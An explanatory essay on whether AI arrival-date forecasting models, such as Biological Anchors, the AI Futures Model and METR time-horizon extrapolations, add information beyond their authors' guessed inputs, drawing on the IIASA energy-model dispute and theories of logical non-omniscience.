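# Whether AI forecasting models add information beyond their subjective inputs

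## What an AI forecasting model contains and what adding information could mean

Forecasters predict when advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will arrive, and how quickly it will improve after that, in two main ways. Some weigh the arguments they know and name a year. Others build an explicit model by choosing numbers for the factors they think matter and equations that link those factors to an arrival date, then calculating the result. The models look more rigorous, but their authors have to guess some of the most important numbers. Critics therefore raise the repackaging objection, that a model's output carries no more information than its author's unaided judgment. Some defenders answer that forecasters learn things from the calculation that they had not worked out. Others make the more modest claim that a written model shows where two forecasters disagree.

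### Inputs, functional form and output

A forecasting model has three parts. The inputs, or parameters, are the numbers or probability distributions that the author supplies. The functional form is the type of equation that connects them. It is exponential if a quantity doubles at fixed intervals, superexponential if each doubling takes less time than the one before, and logistic if growth levels off towards a ceiling. The output is a date or, more often, a probability distribution over dates.

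Some inputs are based on measurements, such as the price of computation, how much companies spend on it and the efficiency of algorithms. A forecaster can extend these trends, though how long they will last is also a judgment. Other inputs have never been observed, such as how much computation it takes to train an AI that transforms the economy, or how capable a system must be to replace a team of programmers. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, states that "only some of the parameter values in the model are grounded in empirical data" and describes the others as "intuitive guesses".

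Forecasters can use judgment again after running a model, so their forecasts can differ from its output. Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, ran that model with his own inputs and got a median of late 2030 for an AI that can do all of a leading AI project's coding. He then moved his personal median to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data.

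### Three kinds of model

Compute-based timelines estimate how much computation is needed to train a transformative AI, meaning one with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, and then estimate when a developer could afford that much. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates the requirement using evidence from biology, such as the computation a human brain performs. Its model is usually called Biological Anchors.

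Takeoff models estimate the speed of change once AI is already doing a good share of the work. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) asks how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. He measures this gap in effective compute, which is the amount of computation used in training multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a developer uses four times as much computation as last year, and better algorithms make each unit go three times as far, effective compute has grown twelvefold. The size of the gap between 20% and 100% is an input set by judgment. In his summary, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson puts it at a factor of 10,000 and calls that his "best guess".

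The third kind extrapolates task length. Researchers measure the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, draw a line through the results for successive systems, and extend it to a length that seems important. The AI 2027 forecast and its successor, the AI Futures Model, start with such a line and add other effects, such as AI speeding up AI research. The kinds overlap, since the AI Futures Model also works in effective compute and uses the task-length trend to estimate how much effective compute it would take to fully automate coding.

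### METR's time horizon and Cotra's horizon length

The task-length measurements come from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled professionals on software and research tasks lasting from about a second to 30 hours, then ran AI agents on the same tasks, about eight times each. For every AI they fitted a curve:

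P(success) = σ(β · (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* and β are numbers fitted separately for each AI, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the AI succeeds half the time, so *h* is its 50% time horizon. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%. Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. They also found that the 50% horizon of leading systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026), in a note by one of the paper's main authors, reported a further sixfold rise in the nine months after publication.

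According to the same note, a time horizon of two hours refers to work that would take a *person* two hours, though it is often misread as how long an AI can work unattended. The AI usually finishes the work much faster.

Even this measured input depends partly on judgment. In the original study, 21 of 169 tasks had no human timings, so researchers estimated their length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the 228 tasks in METR's later suite rely on an expert's estimate of their length. According to METR, averaging the human times in another common way would lengthen the averages by about a quarter. The horizon of a single system is also very imprecise. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. The doubling time is more reliable, because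 an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all the systems together, and because task lengths differ by a factor of roughly 10,000, which makes an error of a quarter small by comparison. The recent part of the trend is less reliable because most of the longer tasks lack human timings. A systematic error in their estimated lengths could distort how much progress appeared to accelerate in 2025.

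Cotra's horizon length is something else altogether. It describes the problem an AI learns from, and it serves as an input to her formula for the computation that training requires:

Training computation = *F* × *H* × *K·P*^α

*F* is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) the AI performs per "subjective second", which is the time it needs to process as much data as a human processes in one second. *P* is the number of adjustable values in the neural network, and *K·P*^α is the number of useful training signals that a network of that size needs. *H*, the effective horizon length, is the subjective time the AI needs to get one such signal, which shows whether a small change to the network made it better or worse. *H* is short for a system learning to produce grammatical English, which can get a signal after almost every word, but it might be years for one learning to run a company.

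Because *H* multiplies everything else, a tenfold longer horizon requires ten times the computation. Cotra considered every value from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible, and her median requirement ranged from about 10^31 to about 10^38 FLOP depending on the value chosen. She called the horizon her "biggest source of uncertainty".

A long time horizon describes what an existing AI can do and suggests that advanced AI is near, whereas a long horizon length increases what training a future AI would require and pushes the forecast date back. The terms are easy to confuse because Kwa and colleagues sometimes call their own measure "horizon length". In a blog post on time horizons, the AI Futures Project introduces the idea with Cotra's definition and says in a footnote that its own is somewhat different.

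### Monte Carlo simulation and sensitivity analysis

A toy extrapolation shows how forecasters handle uncertain inputs. Suppose the best AI has a 50% time horizon of two hours, and the milestone of interest is a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. That is about 6.4 doublings away, which would take about 45 months at seven months per doubling. But the recent pace of four months per doubling may be a better guide, and the milestone may actually require a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, which is about ten doublings away.

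| Time per doubling | Milestone at 167 hours | Milestone at 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 45 months | 70 months |
| 4 months | 26 months | 40 months |

Reading across the table is a sensitivity analysis, which changes one input while holding the others fixed to see how much the output changes. Here the two inputs have similar effects on the output. A sensitivity analysis can also change the functional form. For example, if the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the 45 months in the top left cell fall to about 34.

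Monte Carlo simulation lets all the uncertain inputs vary at once. The forecaster gives each a probability distribution, and a computer draws a value from each, calculates the date, and repeats this thousands of times. If any doubling time between four and seven months is equally likely, and so is any number of doublings between 6.4 and 10, then half of the runs reach the milestone within about 44 months, and four in five take between 33 and 58 months.

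That range reflects only the uncertainty someone entered into the model. It leaves out the chance that the trend breaks, and it depends on two distributions that I picked for convenience, as real forecasters often must.

The same limits apply to published simulations. Kwa and colleagues applied 10,000 random perturbations to their data for each source of noise and got a central date of mid-2029 for a one-month horizon, with an 80% interval about two years wide. They warned that the interval leaves out future changes in the trend and the gap between test tasks and real work, which account for most of their uncertainty. In a 2023 review of timeline forecasts, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, wrote that the dates from a Monte Carlo model of whole brain emulation (running a simulated human brain on a computer) are very sensitive to the author's subjective distributions.

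Sensitivity analysis helps show which guesses change a forecast substantially and which barely affect it. In *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, requiring 80% success instead of 50% moves the extrapolated date by a few months on the recent trend and by about a year on the long-run trend. In the AI Futures Model, by contrast, changing a single parameter can move the arrival of automated coding between 2028 and 2050, according to METR's note. That parameter sets how much easier or harder each successive doubling becomes, and there is little data on its value.

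### Three ways a model could add information

A model can bring in outside data. A forecaster with a vague sense that computers are getting cheaper learns something from a price series, and the forecast then rests partly on that series. A back-test checks a model by running it on past data to see whether it reproduces what happened. Kwa and colleagues found that the trend of 2023–2025, measured without their shortest tasks, agreed with the trend since 2019. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) describes fitting a line only to earlier systems and comparing it with later ones, but adds the caveat that this "cannot validate the future path". A back-test can expose a bad equation, but it does little to test an input such as the horizon at which an AI could replace a programmer, because there is no past case to compare it with.

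A model can also derive consequences that its author had not seen. Real forecasters lack logical omniscience, the idealised ability to know everything that follows from one's beliefs, so they can learn from the arithmetic in the toy example. A forecaster might accept two hours, seven months and 167 hours, and still have answered "about two years" if asked for the date directly. Comparing the model's output with a holistic estimate, a direct judgment of the final date recorded before the calculation, would detect this kind of gain. In a similar case, the AI Futures forecasters report that rebuilding their model moved their median for full coding automation by roughly three to five years and changed their views more than new evidence did. This is evidence against the idea that a model merely returns what its author already thought, but it doesn't show that the new date is better.

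Comparisons between different people's forecasts are harder to interpret. In Epoch AI's review, the median forecast was 2052 for Biological Anchors and 2043 for the forecasting team Samotsvety, which relied on judgment. But people who forecast by judgment may have read the models, and Epoch AI classifies a later personal forecast by Cotra as judgment-based even though she derived it from her own model.

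Finally, a model can improve the inputs because its author has to state each one separately. When the AI Futures Project asked forecasters what time horizon a superhuman coder would need, Lifland's range extended to 1,200 years. When asked why, he said he doubted that METR's tasks were a good proxy for real work, a doubt that would not have been visible from an arrival date alone. Testing whether such prompting makes estimates more accurate requires experiments in which people estimate the same quantity with and without the breakdown, and researchers compare both estimates with the true value.

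The most important test for all three is accuracy once the outcome is known, but for AI timelines that test is mostly unavailable. The substitutes can be weak. For example, the AI 2027 model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, while Lifland's own median was 2030. He now thinks the later date looks more right, but he is comparing it with a newer model rather than an outcome. Individual inputs can be checked sooner. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* relays a finding that both Cotra and Davidson underestimated the yearly growth of effective compute. Because both had written down a growth rate, others could find the error and rerun the calculation with a corrected figure.

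## The case that the models repackage their authors' guesses

Critics of AI timelines say that the models repackage their authors' guesses. Critics of other models made much the same complaint decades ago. In 1964 the economist E. F. Schumacher reviewed a study whose authors had put a mass of arbitrary assumptions into a calculating machine, and wrote that it would have been "cheaper, and indeed more honest, simply to assume the result". Bill Keepin's *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios* (1983), an attack on a well-known set of energy models, ends with that passage.

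The strongest form of the argument is that a calculation only rearranges its inputs and creates no new evidence. If the inputs that decide the answer are guesses, the answer is a guess too, even if a computer drew ten thousand samples to produce it. If the author had just named a year, readers would have known how far to trust it, whereas a chart with a confidence interval looks like a measurement.

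Critics who say the models repackage their authors' guesses mean at least four different things. An author may adjust free parameters until the output matches a date already in mind. The date may follow from one or two guessed inputs, so the rest of the model adds nothing. The model may track the wrong causes, in which case precise inputs don't help. Or the author may run the model honestly and then adjust the result by judgment, so the final forecast still depends on judgment.

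### Tuned parameters

The blogger titotal criticised the curve in the AI 2027 timelines forecast, and its authors defended it. One reader, unsatisfied with the defence, wrote in 2025 that the technical details looked like "free parameters fine-tuned to support the authors' intuitions".

One reader argued that when competent people extend a measured trend in a straight line, the trend is evidence that anyone can check, but when they choose functions to fit their feeling about the date, the graphs add nothing to that feeling. In the reader's view, someone who picks a function that is very sensitive to small changes and then sets its parameters by intuition "might as well draw the graph by hand". The reader still gave the authors' feeling some weight because they had a good record of predicting AI.

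The toy extrapolation from two hours to longer tasks shows how easily a model could repackage its author's guess. Suppose an author privately expects the milestone in about 45 months. If the milestone is a one-month task, steady doublings every seven months give that date. A one-year task gives almost the same date if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. An author who would prefer 30 months can keep the one-month task and make each doubling 15% shorter than the one before. A short data series can't rule out any of these choices, so the author can pick whichever gives the preferred date.

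Lifland conceded that he had probably fitted the parameters to his existing beliefs to some extent, though he had tried not to, and he agreed that the number of free parameters is a reason to distrust the forecast. He also said that the modelling had changed his mind, first towards earlier dates and then somewhat later ones, and that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, had pushed his own date back to 2028 in significant part because of the model. If so, the model did more than reproduce what its authors already believed. But this is Lifland's own account, and the changes were fairly small. He pointed out that the published forecast had prominently shown results from three people or groups. Inputs from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gave a median of 2032, while the other two sets gave 2027 or 2028. He meant this as a sign that the authors had been open about their uncertainty,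 but it also shows how much the output depends on who supplies the inputs.

Another participant thought the critic had misunderstood the model's purpose. On this view, the authors had formed their beliefs through broad arguments and by writing out scenarios, then used the model to check that those beliefs didn't contradict known trends. The critic answered that such a check is easy to pass when the people being checked can choose the curve.

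They also disagreed about whether METR's trend avoids this problem. The critic accepted it as evidence independent of anyone's intuitions. The other participant replied that METR's tasks are unusually well specified, and that a trend measured on forecasting, writing or graphic design would look drastically different. So although METR measured the trend, it takes a good deal of judgment to conclude that a long time horizon on its tasks means AI can automate AI research.

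### Precise numbers for the wrong causes

Eliezer Yudkowsky's main objection to Biological Anchors would stand even if Cotra had measured every input exactly. Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made it in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary dialogue with forecasters who had used biology to predict when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. AGI is an AI about as versatile as a person. One forecaster was the roboticist Hans Moravec, who started from the computing power of a human brain and in 1988 predicted human-level AI between 2010 and 2020. Another, from around 2006, started from the far larger amount of computation that evolution needed to produce the brain. The last was Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Cotra wrote her report.

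Yudkowsky thought they had all made the same mistake. He argued that how much computation a mind needs depends on how it works and on how its makers search for the design. Brains use computation so differently from engineered systems that we can't estimate what one needs from what the other uses. A sympathetic reader concluded from this that anyone who knew how to turn a given amount of computation into AGI would already know how to build it and would be very close to finishing.

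Cotra's formula takes as inputs the size of a neural network and the number of training signals it requires. Yudkowsky replied that the first AGI might not have those properties, since much of it might not be a neural network. If AGI arrived in 2040, he expected its makers to get there "via some route that you don't know how to take".

Yudkowsky also proposed a back-test. Cotra assumed that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result about every two and a half years, so ten years of progress would mean four halvings, or a factor of 16. On that assumption, a team with the techniques of 2006 and 8 to 16 times the computing power behind AlphaGo, the program that beat top professional Go players a decade later, should have been able to build a program that played Go at a professional level. Yudkowsky treated this as plainly false. The back-test is only a thought experiment,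 but it does expose a weakness in the assumption, because a smooth average rate hides the occasional invention without which no affordable amount of computation would have been enough.

In his essay, Yudkowsky also suspected that Cotra's 2020 report had been tuned to produce its median of about 2050. That date fit the writer Charles Platt's observation that forecasters always put strong AI about thirty years away, and Yudkowsky asked what "tunable underdetermined parameters" had produced such a good match.

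Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, replied that most of the essay is aimed at assumptions Cotra had explicitly declined to make. She did not claim that anyone would build transformative AI by training one enormous network as her formula describes. She argued that by the time this expensive method becomes affordable, somebody will probably have succeeded with it or with something cheaper. Karnofsky calls this bounding the date rather than pinpointing it, meaning that it gives a rough latest date and transformative AI may well arrive sooner.

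Yudkowsky had anticipated this answer. A slow method sets a latest date only if it eventually works, and he doubted that this one would. He suspected that the design behind GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level, however much computation went into it. Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to that design would probably work, given decades of further refinement. This part of the dispute is factual, and events have favoured Karnofsky so far. Systems such as Claude Opus 4.5 perform far better than GPT-3 on METR's tasks. It isn't a clean test, though, because developers have changed their training methods as well as adding computation.

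Karnofsky disputed that past forecasts fit the thirty-year rule closely. He also thought Moravec's dates looked impressive for 1988, compared with the common intuition that AI was nowhere close. But he conceded that Biological Anchors contains no positive argument for changing the mind of someone who already expects AGI soon on other grounds. Its main use is to persuade people who start from the common intuition.

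Another defender of the framework replaced Cotra's six biological anchors with a personal distribution for the computation required, only partly informed by the anchors. This avoids Yudkowsky's complaint about brains and evolution but strengthens the repackaging objection, because the most important input is now openly one person's guess. Only the trends in prices, spending and algorithms still come from outside.

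### Judgment applied after the calculation

Turning a rough latest date into a forecast requires another judgment. Cotra's model gives the probability that some project could afford the necessary computation by a given year, not the probability that transformative AI will exist by then. As a forecast of transformative AI, she expected the figure to be too high for a year like 2025, when data shortages, testing or regulation could still hold developers back, and too low for a year like 2075, by which time someone would probably have found another way to build it. She weighed these considerations and treated the output as a rough central estimate. She admitted that this meant "mentally running together a large cloud of heterogeneous considerations" that a fully transparent analysis would handle separately.

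Karnofsky's own median was about 2060, ten years later than the report's. He explained that he and Cotra both tend to push dates back because they think claims of this kind carry a burden of proof. He also knew several people who had drawn on the same report and arrived at medians of 15 years or less, which he took to show that someone can use Biological Anchors without accepting a thirty-year estimate. A critic can argue from the same fact that if people's medians range from 15 to 40 years, their own judgment must strongly affect their estimates.

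Adjusting a model's output can be reasonable. Lifland gave reasons for setting his own date later than the AI Futures Model's, and a forecaster who knows that a calculation leaves out data shortages should account for them. Adjustments become a problem if they always return the author to their original estimate. To check for this, readers would need to see the author's estimate from before the modelling, the model's raw output and the final forecast. The early estimate is easily lost because authors' opinions shift while they build the model.

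### The IIASA energy models

Even a model that was built honestly and left unadjusted can add little to its inputs. If one or two guessed inputs determine the output, the remaining equations only make the model look thorough. The blogger nostalgebraist has made a version of this criticism of Biological Anchors. The AI Futures Model is open to the same criticism because its forecast date depends heavily on one poorly known parameter. The clearest precedent is a dispute about the world's energy supply.

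The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research institute near Vienna, spent more than seven years, over 225 person-years of work and about $6.5 million on a study of global energy. The final report, *Energy in a Finite World* (1981), contained a high-growth and a low-growth scenario for seven world regions up to 2030. It described three linked computer models: one for energy demand, one for the cheapest supply that would meet it, and one for the effects on the economy. According to the report, the modelers repeated this loop until the models agreed. Keepin came to IIASA in 1981 to study the models, found problems that troubled him, and began to investigate what the models contributed.

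He treated the models as a black box. He took the demand projections as given, picked the supply inputs that seemed most important, and combined them with a hand calculator. He called the result a "scenariette" and plotted it on the same graph as the published output.

For oil in the region that included Western Europe and Japan, the modellers had entered how much was available at each of several prices, and a ceiling on how much the region could extract each year. Keepin's rule was to extract the cheapest oil at the maximum rate until it ran out, then move to the next price. The cheapest category held 17.48 terawatt-years, enough to last until shortly after 2020 at that rate. The model's output almost exactly matched the curve this rule produced. Coal required no calculation, because the model's output was identical to the extraction ceiling, which started at 550 gigawatt-years a year in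 1980 and reached 1,000 in 2015.

Electricity took a little more work. Hydroelectric power was the cheapest source, followed by conventional nuclear reactors, fast breeder reactors (which produce more nuclear fuel than they use) and coal. Keepin stacked the sources in that order, each up to its ceiling, until they met demand. The ceilings on new capacity mostly came from one equation:

*y*ₜ = γ · *y*ₜ₋₁ + *g*

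Here *y*ₜ is the capacity added in period *t*, γ is a fixed growth factor, and *g* is the capacity added in the technology's first period. If γ were 1.5 and *g* were 2, the first four additions would be 2, 5, 9.5 and 16.25. Together with a start date, γ and *g* determined how fast breeder reactors could spread. In the high-growth scenario, the published output matched Keepin's stack up to 2010. It differed somewhat after 2015 because the modellers had penalised leaving too many coal plants idle.

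Keepin called the models "largely trivial" and the projections "opinion, rather than credible scientific analysis". He criticised only the supply projections and praised other parts of the programme. The following year, in the journal article *A technical appraisal of the IIASA energy scenarios* (1984), he repeated that several of the main results had passed through the models unchanged. He and Brian Wynne, who had written his own critique of the study, also took the dispute to *Nature*.

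He found the projections fragile as well. In the region with Western Europe and Japan, electricity cost $143 per kilowatt-year from breeders and $136 from conventional reactors. When the model's cheap uranium ran out in 2005, the conventional figure rose to $146. Breeders were then about 2% cheaper, which was enough for the model to expand them as fast as their ceiling allowed. In the low-growth scenario for Latin America, the modellers had assumed that 1.6% of the available uranium was cheap. Raising that guess to 8.7% keeps breeders out until after 2030.

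Häfele, who led the study, nevertheless presented a nuclear share of about 23% of the world's energy in 2030 as a robust conclusion. The only published test of electricity costs doubled the cost of every source at once. This left their cost ranking unchanged, and the model selects sources by that ranking.

Häfele and Rogner, one of his modellers, replied to the working paper in *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios?* (1984), which challenged Keepin's most dramatic result. Keepin had reported that raising nuclear costs by 16% and the coal ceiling by 7% would eliminate nuclear electricity in the United States and Canada by 2030, whereas the original scenario gave it a 77% share. When Häfele and Rogner made those changes in the actual model, much of the nuclear electricity remained. They also found that Keepin's 7% referred to the coal available over the whole fifty years, and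 that he had raised the ceiling for 2030 by almost 40%.

| United States and Canada, low-growth scenario | Nuclear electricity in 2030 (gigawatt-years per year) |
|---|---|
| Original scenario | 491 |
| Nuclear costs up 16%, coal ceiling up 7%, model rerun | 160 |
| Nuclear costs up 16%, coal ceiling up almost 40% by 2030, model rerun | 17 |
| Keepin's hand calculation | 0 |

Keepin was wrong that nuclear power would disappear, and his description of the change in coal was misleading, but the rerun supports his larger point. A 16% change in one cost and a 7% change in one ceiling cut nuclear electricity by two-thirds, and breeder output fell from 301 to 37. Häfele and Rogner themselves explained that in a model of this type the slightest advantage flips the solution from one source to another, although the real world mostly doesn't behave that way.

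The modellers had a better answer to the charge of triviality. They argued that tracing the output back to the limits that matter is easy only after someone has identified those limits. Coal experts had worked out the extraction ceilings, and the import ceilings took account of harbour capacity and how much other regions were willing to export. The modellers wrote that the models were meant to keep many such numbers consistent, and that they had never intended to forecast. As an example, they cited Keepin's earlier argument that a small rise in nuclear costs would let coal take over in the region with Western Europe and Japan. That region was already using all the coal its limits allowed. The models also produced figures that nobody had entered, such as how strongly energy demand responds to prices.

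However, this defence doesn't support Häfele's claim to have reached robust conclusions about the world, because a consistency check can show that a plan breaks its own limits but not that the limits are right. When he and Rogner defended the breeder reactors, they cited research from outside the model suggesting that uranium for conventional reactors would last only until 2020 or 2030. That research may have been a good reason to expect breeders, but they had it before they ran the model.

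The two sides agreed that the limits left little room for the model's results to vary. Häfele and Rogner presented this as a finding that few energy futures are feasible in a finite world. Keepin had suspected that this narrow range came from the modellers' arbitrary choice of limits, and that it could make a fragile result look stable. Schrattenholzer (1992) still wrote of the argument's "reverberations" in *The IIASA scenarios of 1981 compared with the IEW results of 1992*.

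### What would refute the objection

The IIASA case applies only partly to AI forecasting. The IIASA modellers entered a path for coal production and got the same path back. Biological Anchors instead calculates an arrival date from several inputs, and an author may not foresee the result.

One good counterexample would refute the most sweeping form of the objection, which holds that no model ever carries more information than its author's unaided judgment. A forecaster would have to write down a date, build a model without new data, get a different date from it, and find that the model's date was closer to the actual one. A single case could still be luck, and critics could reply that such cases are rare. Settling that would take a record of many forecasts.

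An author can rule out tuning by fixing the inputs before seeing any output. Getting the inputs from people who don't know how each one affects the date would be better still. If the result is then far from the author's earlier estimate, and the author publishes it anyway, tuning can't explain the difference. The changes of mind that Lifland describes are weaker evidence, because the authors could have looked at the output while they were still choosing the inputs.

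Keepin's hand calculation can be used to test whether an AI forecasting model's complexity matters. Someone could reduce the model to its two most influential inputs and see how much the forecast date changes. A shift of several years would mean the discarded parts mattered. If the date hardly moves, the full model was needlessly complicated, but the short version may still be informative if the two inputs are measurements. For example, the reader who objected that the AI 2027 model was tuned was content with a straight line through METR's data.

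Yudkowsky's complaint about causes should be tested against past milestones. A forecaster would apply the method using only what people knew in, say, 2010, and see whether it gives roughly the right date for professional-level Go or for fluent machine-written prose. The forecaster would have to choose the milestones in advance, or they could again tune the method to fit. Even a good result would not show that the same causes will determine when transformative AI arrives, but repeated failures would strongly support Yudkowsky's complaint.

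Forecasters can judge adjustments made after the calculation by scoring the unaided estimate, the raw output and the adjusted forecast against what happens. If the adjusted forecast beats the unaided one, the model helped, even though the forecaster's judgment determined the final number. Nobody can do this yet for transformative AI, but forecasters can do it for quantities they will know within a year or two, such as the growth of effective compute, as long as they write down the unaided estimate before they start modeling.

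## The case that calculation tells forecasters something they did not know

Forecasters often find the results of their own models surprising, because they don't see everything that their beliefs imply. An ideal reasoner who believed a deterministic model's inputs and equations would learn nothing by running it, because the output follows from them. The same is true of Monte Carlo simulation, since the distributions that a forecaster enters already fix the distribution of dates, and the computer only approximates it.

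### Why probability theory assumes logical omniscience

Standard probability theory assumes logical omniscience. If *A* implies *B*, then *B* must be at least as probable as *A*, and P(*B* | *A*) must equal 1. Let *A* be a forecaster's inputs and equations, and *B* the date they imply. The theory then requires anyone who supposes *A* to be certain of *B*, whether or not they have done the arithmetic.

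*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) shows how demanding it is to always obey the rules of probability, as a perfect Bayesian does. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. This is a mathematical truth, so it follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Most people who haven't computed the digit would say there is a 10% chance that it is a 7, which seems sensible but breaks the rules.

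The usual defence of the rules is the Dutch book argument. If someone's probabilities break the rules, a bookmaker can offer them a set of bets that each look fair but together lose money whatever happens. Someone who gives the digit a 10% chance of being a 7 will sell for 10 cents a ticket that pays a dollar if it is. If the digit is a 7, the ticket pays out in every possible world, so the seller is certain to lose 90 cents.

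The philosopher Ian Hacking opened *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967) with a puzzle from the statistician L. J. Savage. Under the theory of personal probability, a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π must compute it, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Hacking weakened the theory so that people have to be certain only of the logical truths they know. A bookmaker who has computed the digit can still take money from people who haven't, but a bookmaker who already knows the result of a horse race can also take money from people who don't, and their ignorance isn't irrational.

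Under Hacking's weaker rule, a forecaster who believes three inputs but has not yet combined them can reasonably be unsure of the date they imply. Savage's point about the effort of calculating does little to justify staying unsure, though, because a simple timeline calculation takes a few minutes.

The statistician I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950. In a 1977 paper on computer chess, he used the term *dynamic probability* for a probability that changes through thinking, without new evidence. The rules of chess and the position of the pieces settle whether White can force a win, so a logically omniscient player would give a probability of 0% or 100%. A human player might start at 60% and learn enough from analysing a few lines of play to reach 90%. In the same way, a forecaster's probability that AI will arrive by 2030 can change when they multiply numbers they had already accepted.

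### What logical induction proves

Hacking's rule allows people to be unsure of logical facts but doesn't settle how sure they should be. Garrabrant and colleagues, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a partial answer in which a reasoner's probabilities are prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. A slow process proves theorems one after another while traders look for wrong prices.

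Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. Once the theorem is proved, each new share costs 50 cents and immediately pays a dollar, so the trader's profit grows without limit while the possible loss stays bounded. Garrabrant and colleagues call this exploiting the market. A *logical inductor* is a reasoner whose prices no trader can exploit with an efficient strategy (roughly, a strategy whose computing time doesn't grow too fast from day to day). Their main theorem is that a computer program can produce such prices, whatever process supplies the proofs.

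The price of every statement eventually settles down, because otherwise a trader could keep buying low and selling high. In the limit, the prices obey the ordinary laws of probability, so the reasoner approaches logical omniscience but never reaches it.

A logical inductor can also give sensible probabilities to statements before they are proved. A series of true statements might be easy to write down but increasingly slow to prove, with the first taking a day, the second ten days and the third a hundred. The inductor eventually learns the pattern and gives each new statement a probability close to one on the day it comes up, long before it is proved. If it can find no usable pattern in the digits of π, it learns to give a remote digit a 10% chance of being a 7.

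These results show that uncertainty about the output of a known computation can be treated rigorously. They also suggest that experienced modellers should learn less from calculation than beginners do. Someone who has extrapolated many exponential trends may guess the next answer quite well before working it out.

The mathematics gives little practical help. Garrabrant and colleagues call their method "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Its guarantees concern the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. The algorithm also doesn't decide which problems to work on, as a forecaster with limited time must. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the theory, likewise offers only a partial solution.

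The theory also covers only the logical part of a forecast. A computer can check whether a set of inputs implies a date in 2030, but calculation cannot prove that AI able to replace a programmer will exist in 2030, because that is a claim about the world.

### Simulations as arguments

Beisbart and Norton (2012) argue in *Why Monte Carlo Simulations Are Inferences and Not Experiments* that a Monte Carlo simulation is an inference, meaning that it transforms what someone already knows. It can look like an experiment because a computer draws thousands of random numbers and nobody knows the result beforehand. But discovery, in their sense, requires observing the world, as a physicist does when measuring the charge of an electron. When a physicist simulates a particle's random motion instead, everything the simulation shows about real particles comes from the assumptions the physicist put in.

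The random numbers are only a convenience. Beisbart and Norton give the example of adding up every whole number from one to a million. Someone could instead draw 10,000 of them at random, add those and scale up the result, which would probably be within 1.15% of the true sum. Nobody learns anything about the world from the draws, and a different set would give nearly the same answer. Likewise, more draws in a forecasting model reduce the sampling error but don't make the guessed inputs more reliable.

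So far this supports the critics, but Beisbart and Norton also hold that an inference can produce new knowledge simply because nobody knew the result before. *How can computer simulations produce new knowledge?* (Beisbart, 2012) addresses the objection that a conclusion can't be new if it was already contained in what someone knew. Beisbart replies that people don't automatically know everything that follows from their knowledge, and that a conclusion is new to a person who didn't believe it before.

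Critics who say that models only repackage their inputs are therefore right if they mean that calculation adds no evidence about the world, but wrong if they mean that authors can't learn anything from their own models. On Beisbart's account, a simulation gives knowledge only if its premises are true and support the conclusion, and many AI forecasting models can't be shown to meet that condition. When some of the premises are guesses, the author learns what the guesses imply, which is useful but isn't knowledge of when AI will arrive.

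### A forecaster with inconsistent beliefs

Suppose a forecaster believes that the best AI has a time horizon of one hour, that the horizon doubles every four months, and that an AI could replace a programmer once its horizon reaches 2,000 hours, or one working year. Asked when this will happen, the forecaster says it feels about ten years away.

The milestone is log₂(2,000/1), or about 11, doublings away. At four months per doubling, the forecaster's stated beliefs imply that reaching it will take about 44 months, but the holistic estimate is 120 months. People tend to underestimate how quickly repeated doubling adds up, so a forecaster could easily hold both views without noticing the conflict.

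The calculation shows that at least one of the forecaster's beliefs has to change, but not which one. The forecaster could accept 44 months, or keep the ten years and give up one of the other beliefs. The table gives the change needed if everything else stayed the same.

| Belief to change | Original belief | What a ten-year forecast requires |
|---|---|---|
| Current time horizon | 1 hour | About 7 milliseconds |
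| Doubling time | 4 months | About 11 months |
| Horizon needed to replace a programmer | 2,000 hours | About a billion hours |
| Pace of doubling | Constant | Each doubling takes about 19% longer than the one before |
| Delay after the horizon reaches 2,000 hours | None | 76 months |

Two of these changes are absurd, because nobody thinks the best AI can only manage tasks lasting a few milliseconds, and a billion hours is more than 500,000 working years. Even requiring 1,200 working years, the top of the range Lifland gave for the horizon, would give a forecast of only about 85 months. So to justify ten years, the forecaster needs a much slower trend or a long delay between success on test tasks and success at real work, and can't just say that programming is a bit harder than it looks.

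By working through the table, the forecaster can learn where to look for evidence. If they assumed progress would soon slow, they can now ask whether a slowdown of 19% per doubling is plausible. If they find no reason for a slowdown or a delay, their ten-year intuition starts to look like the result of not doing the arithmetic.

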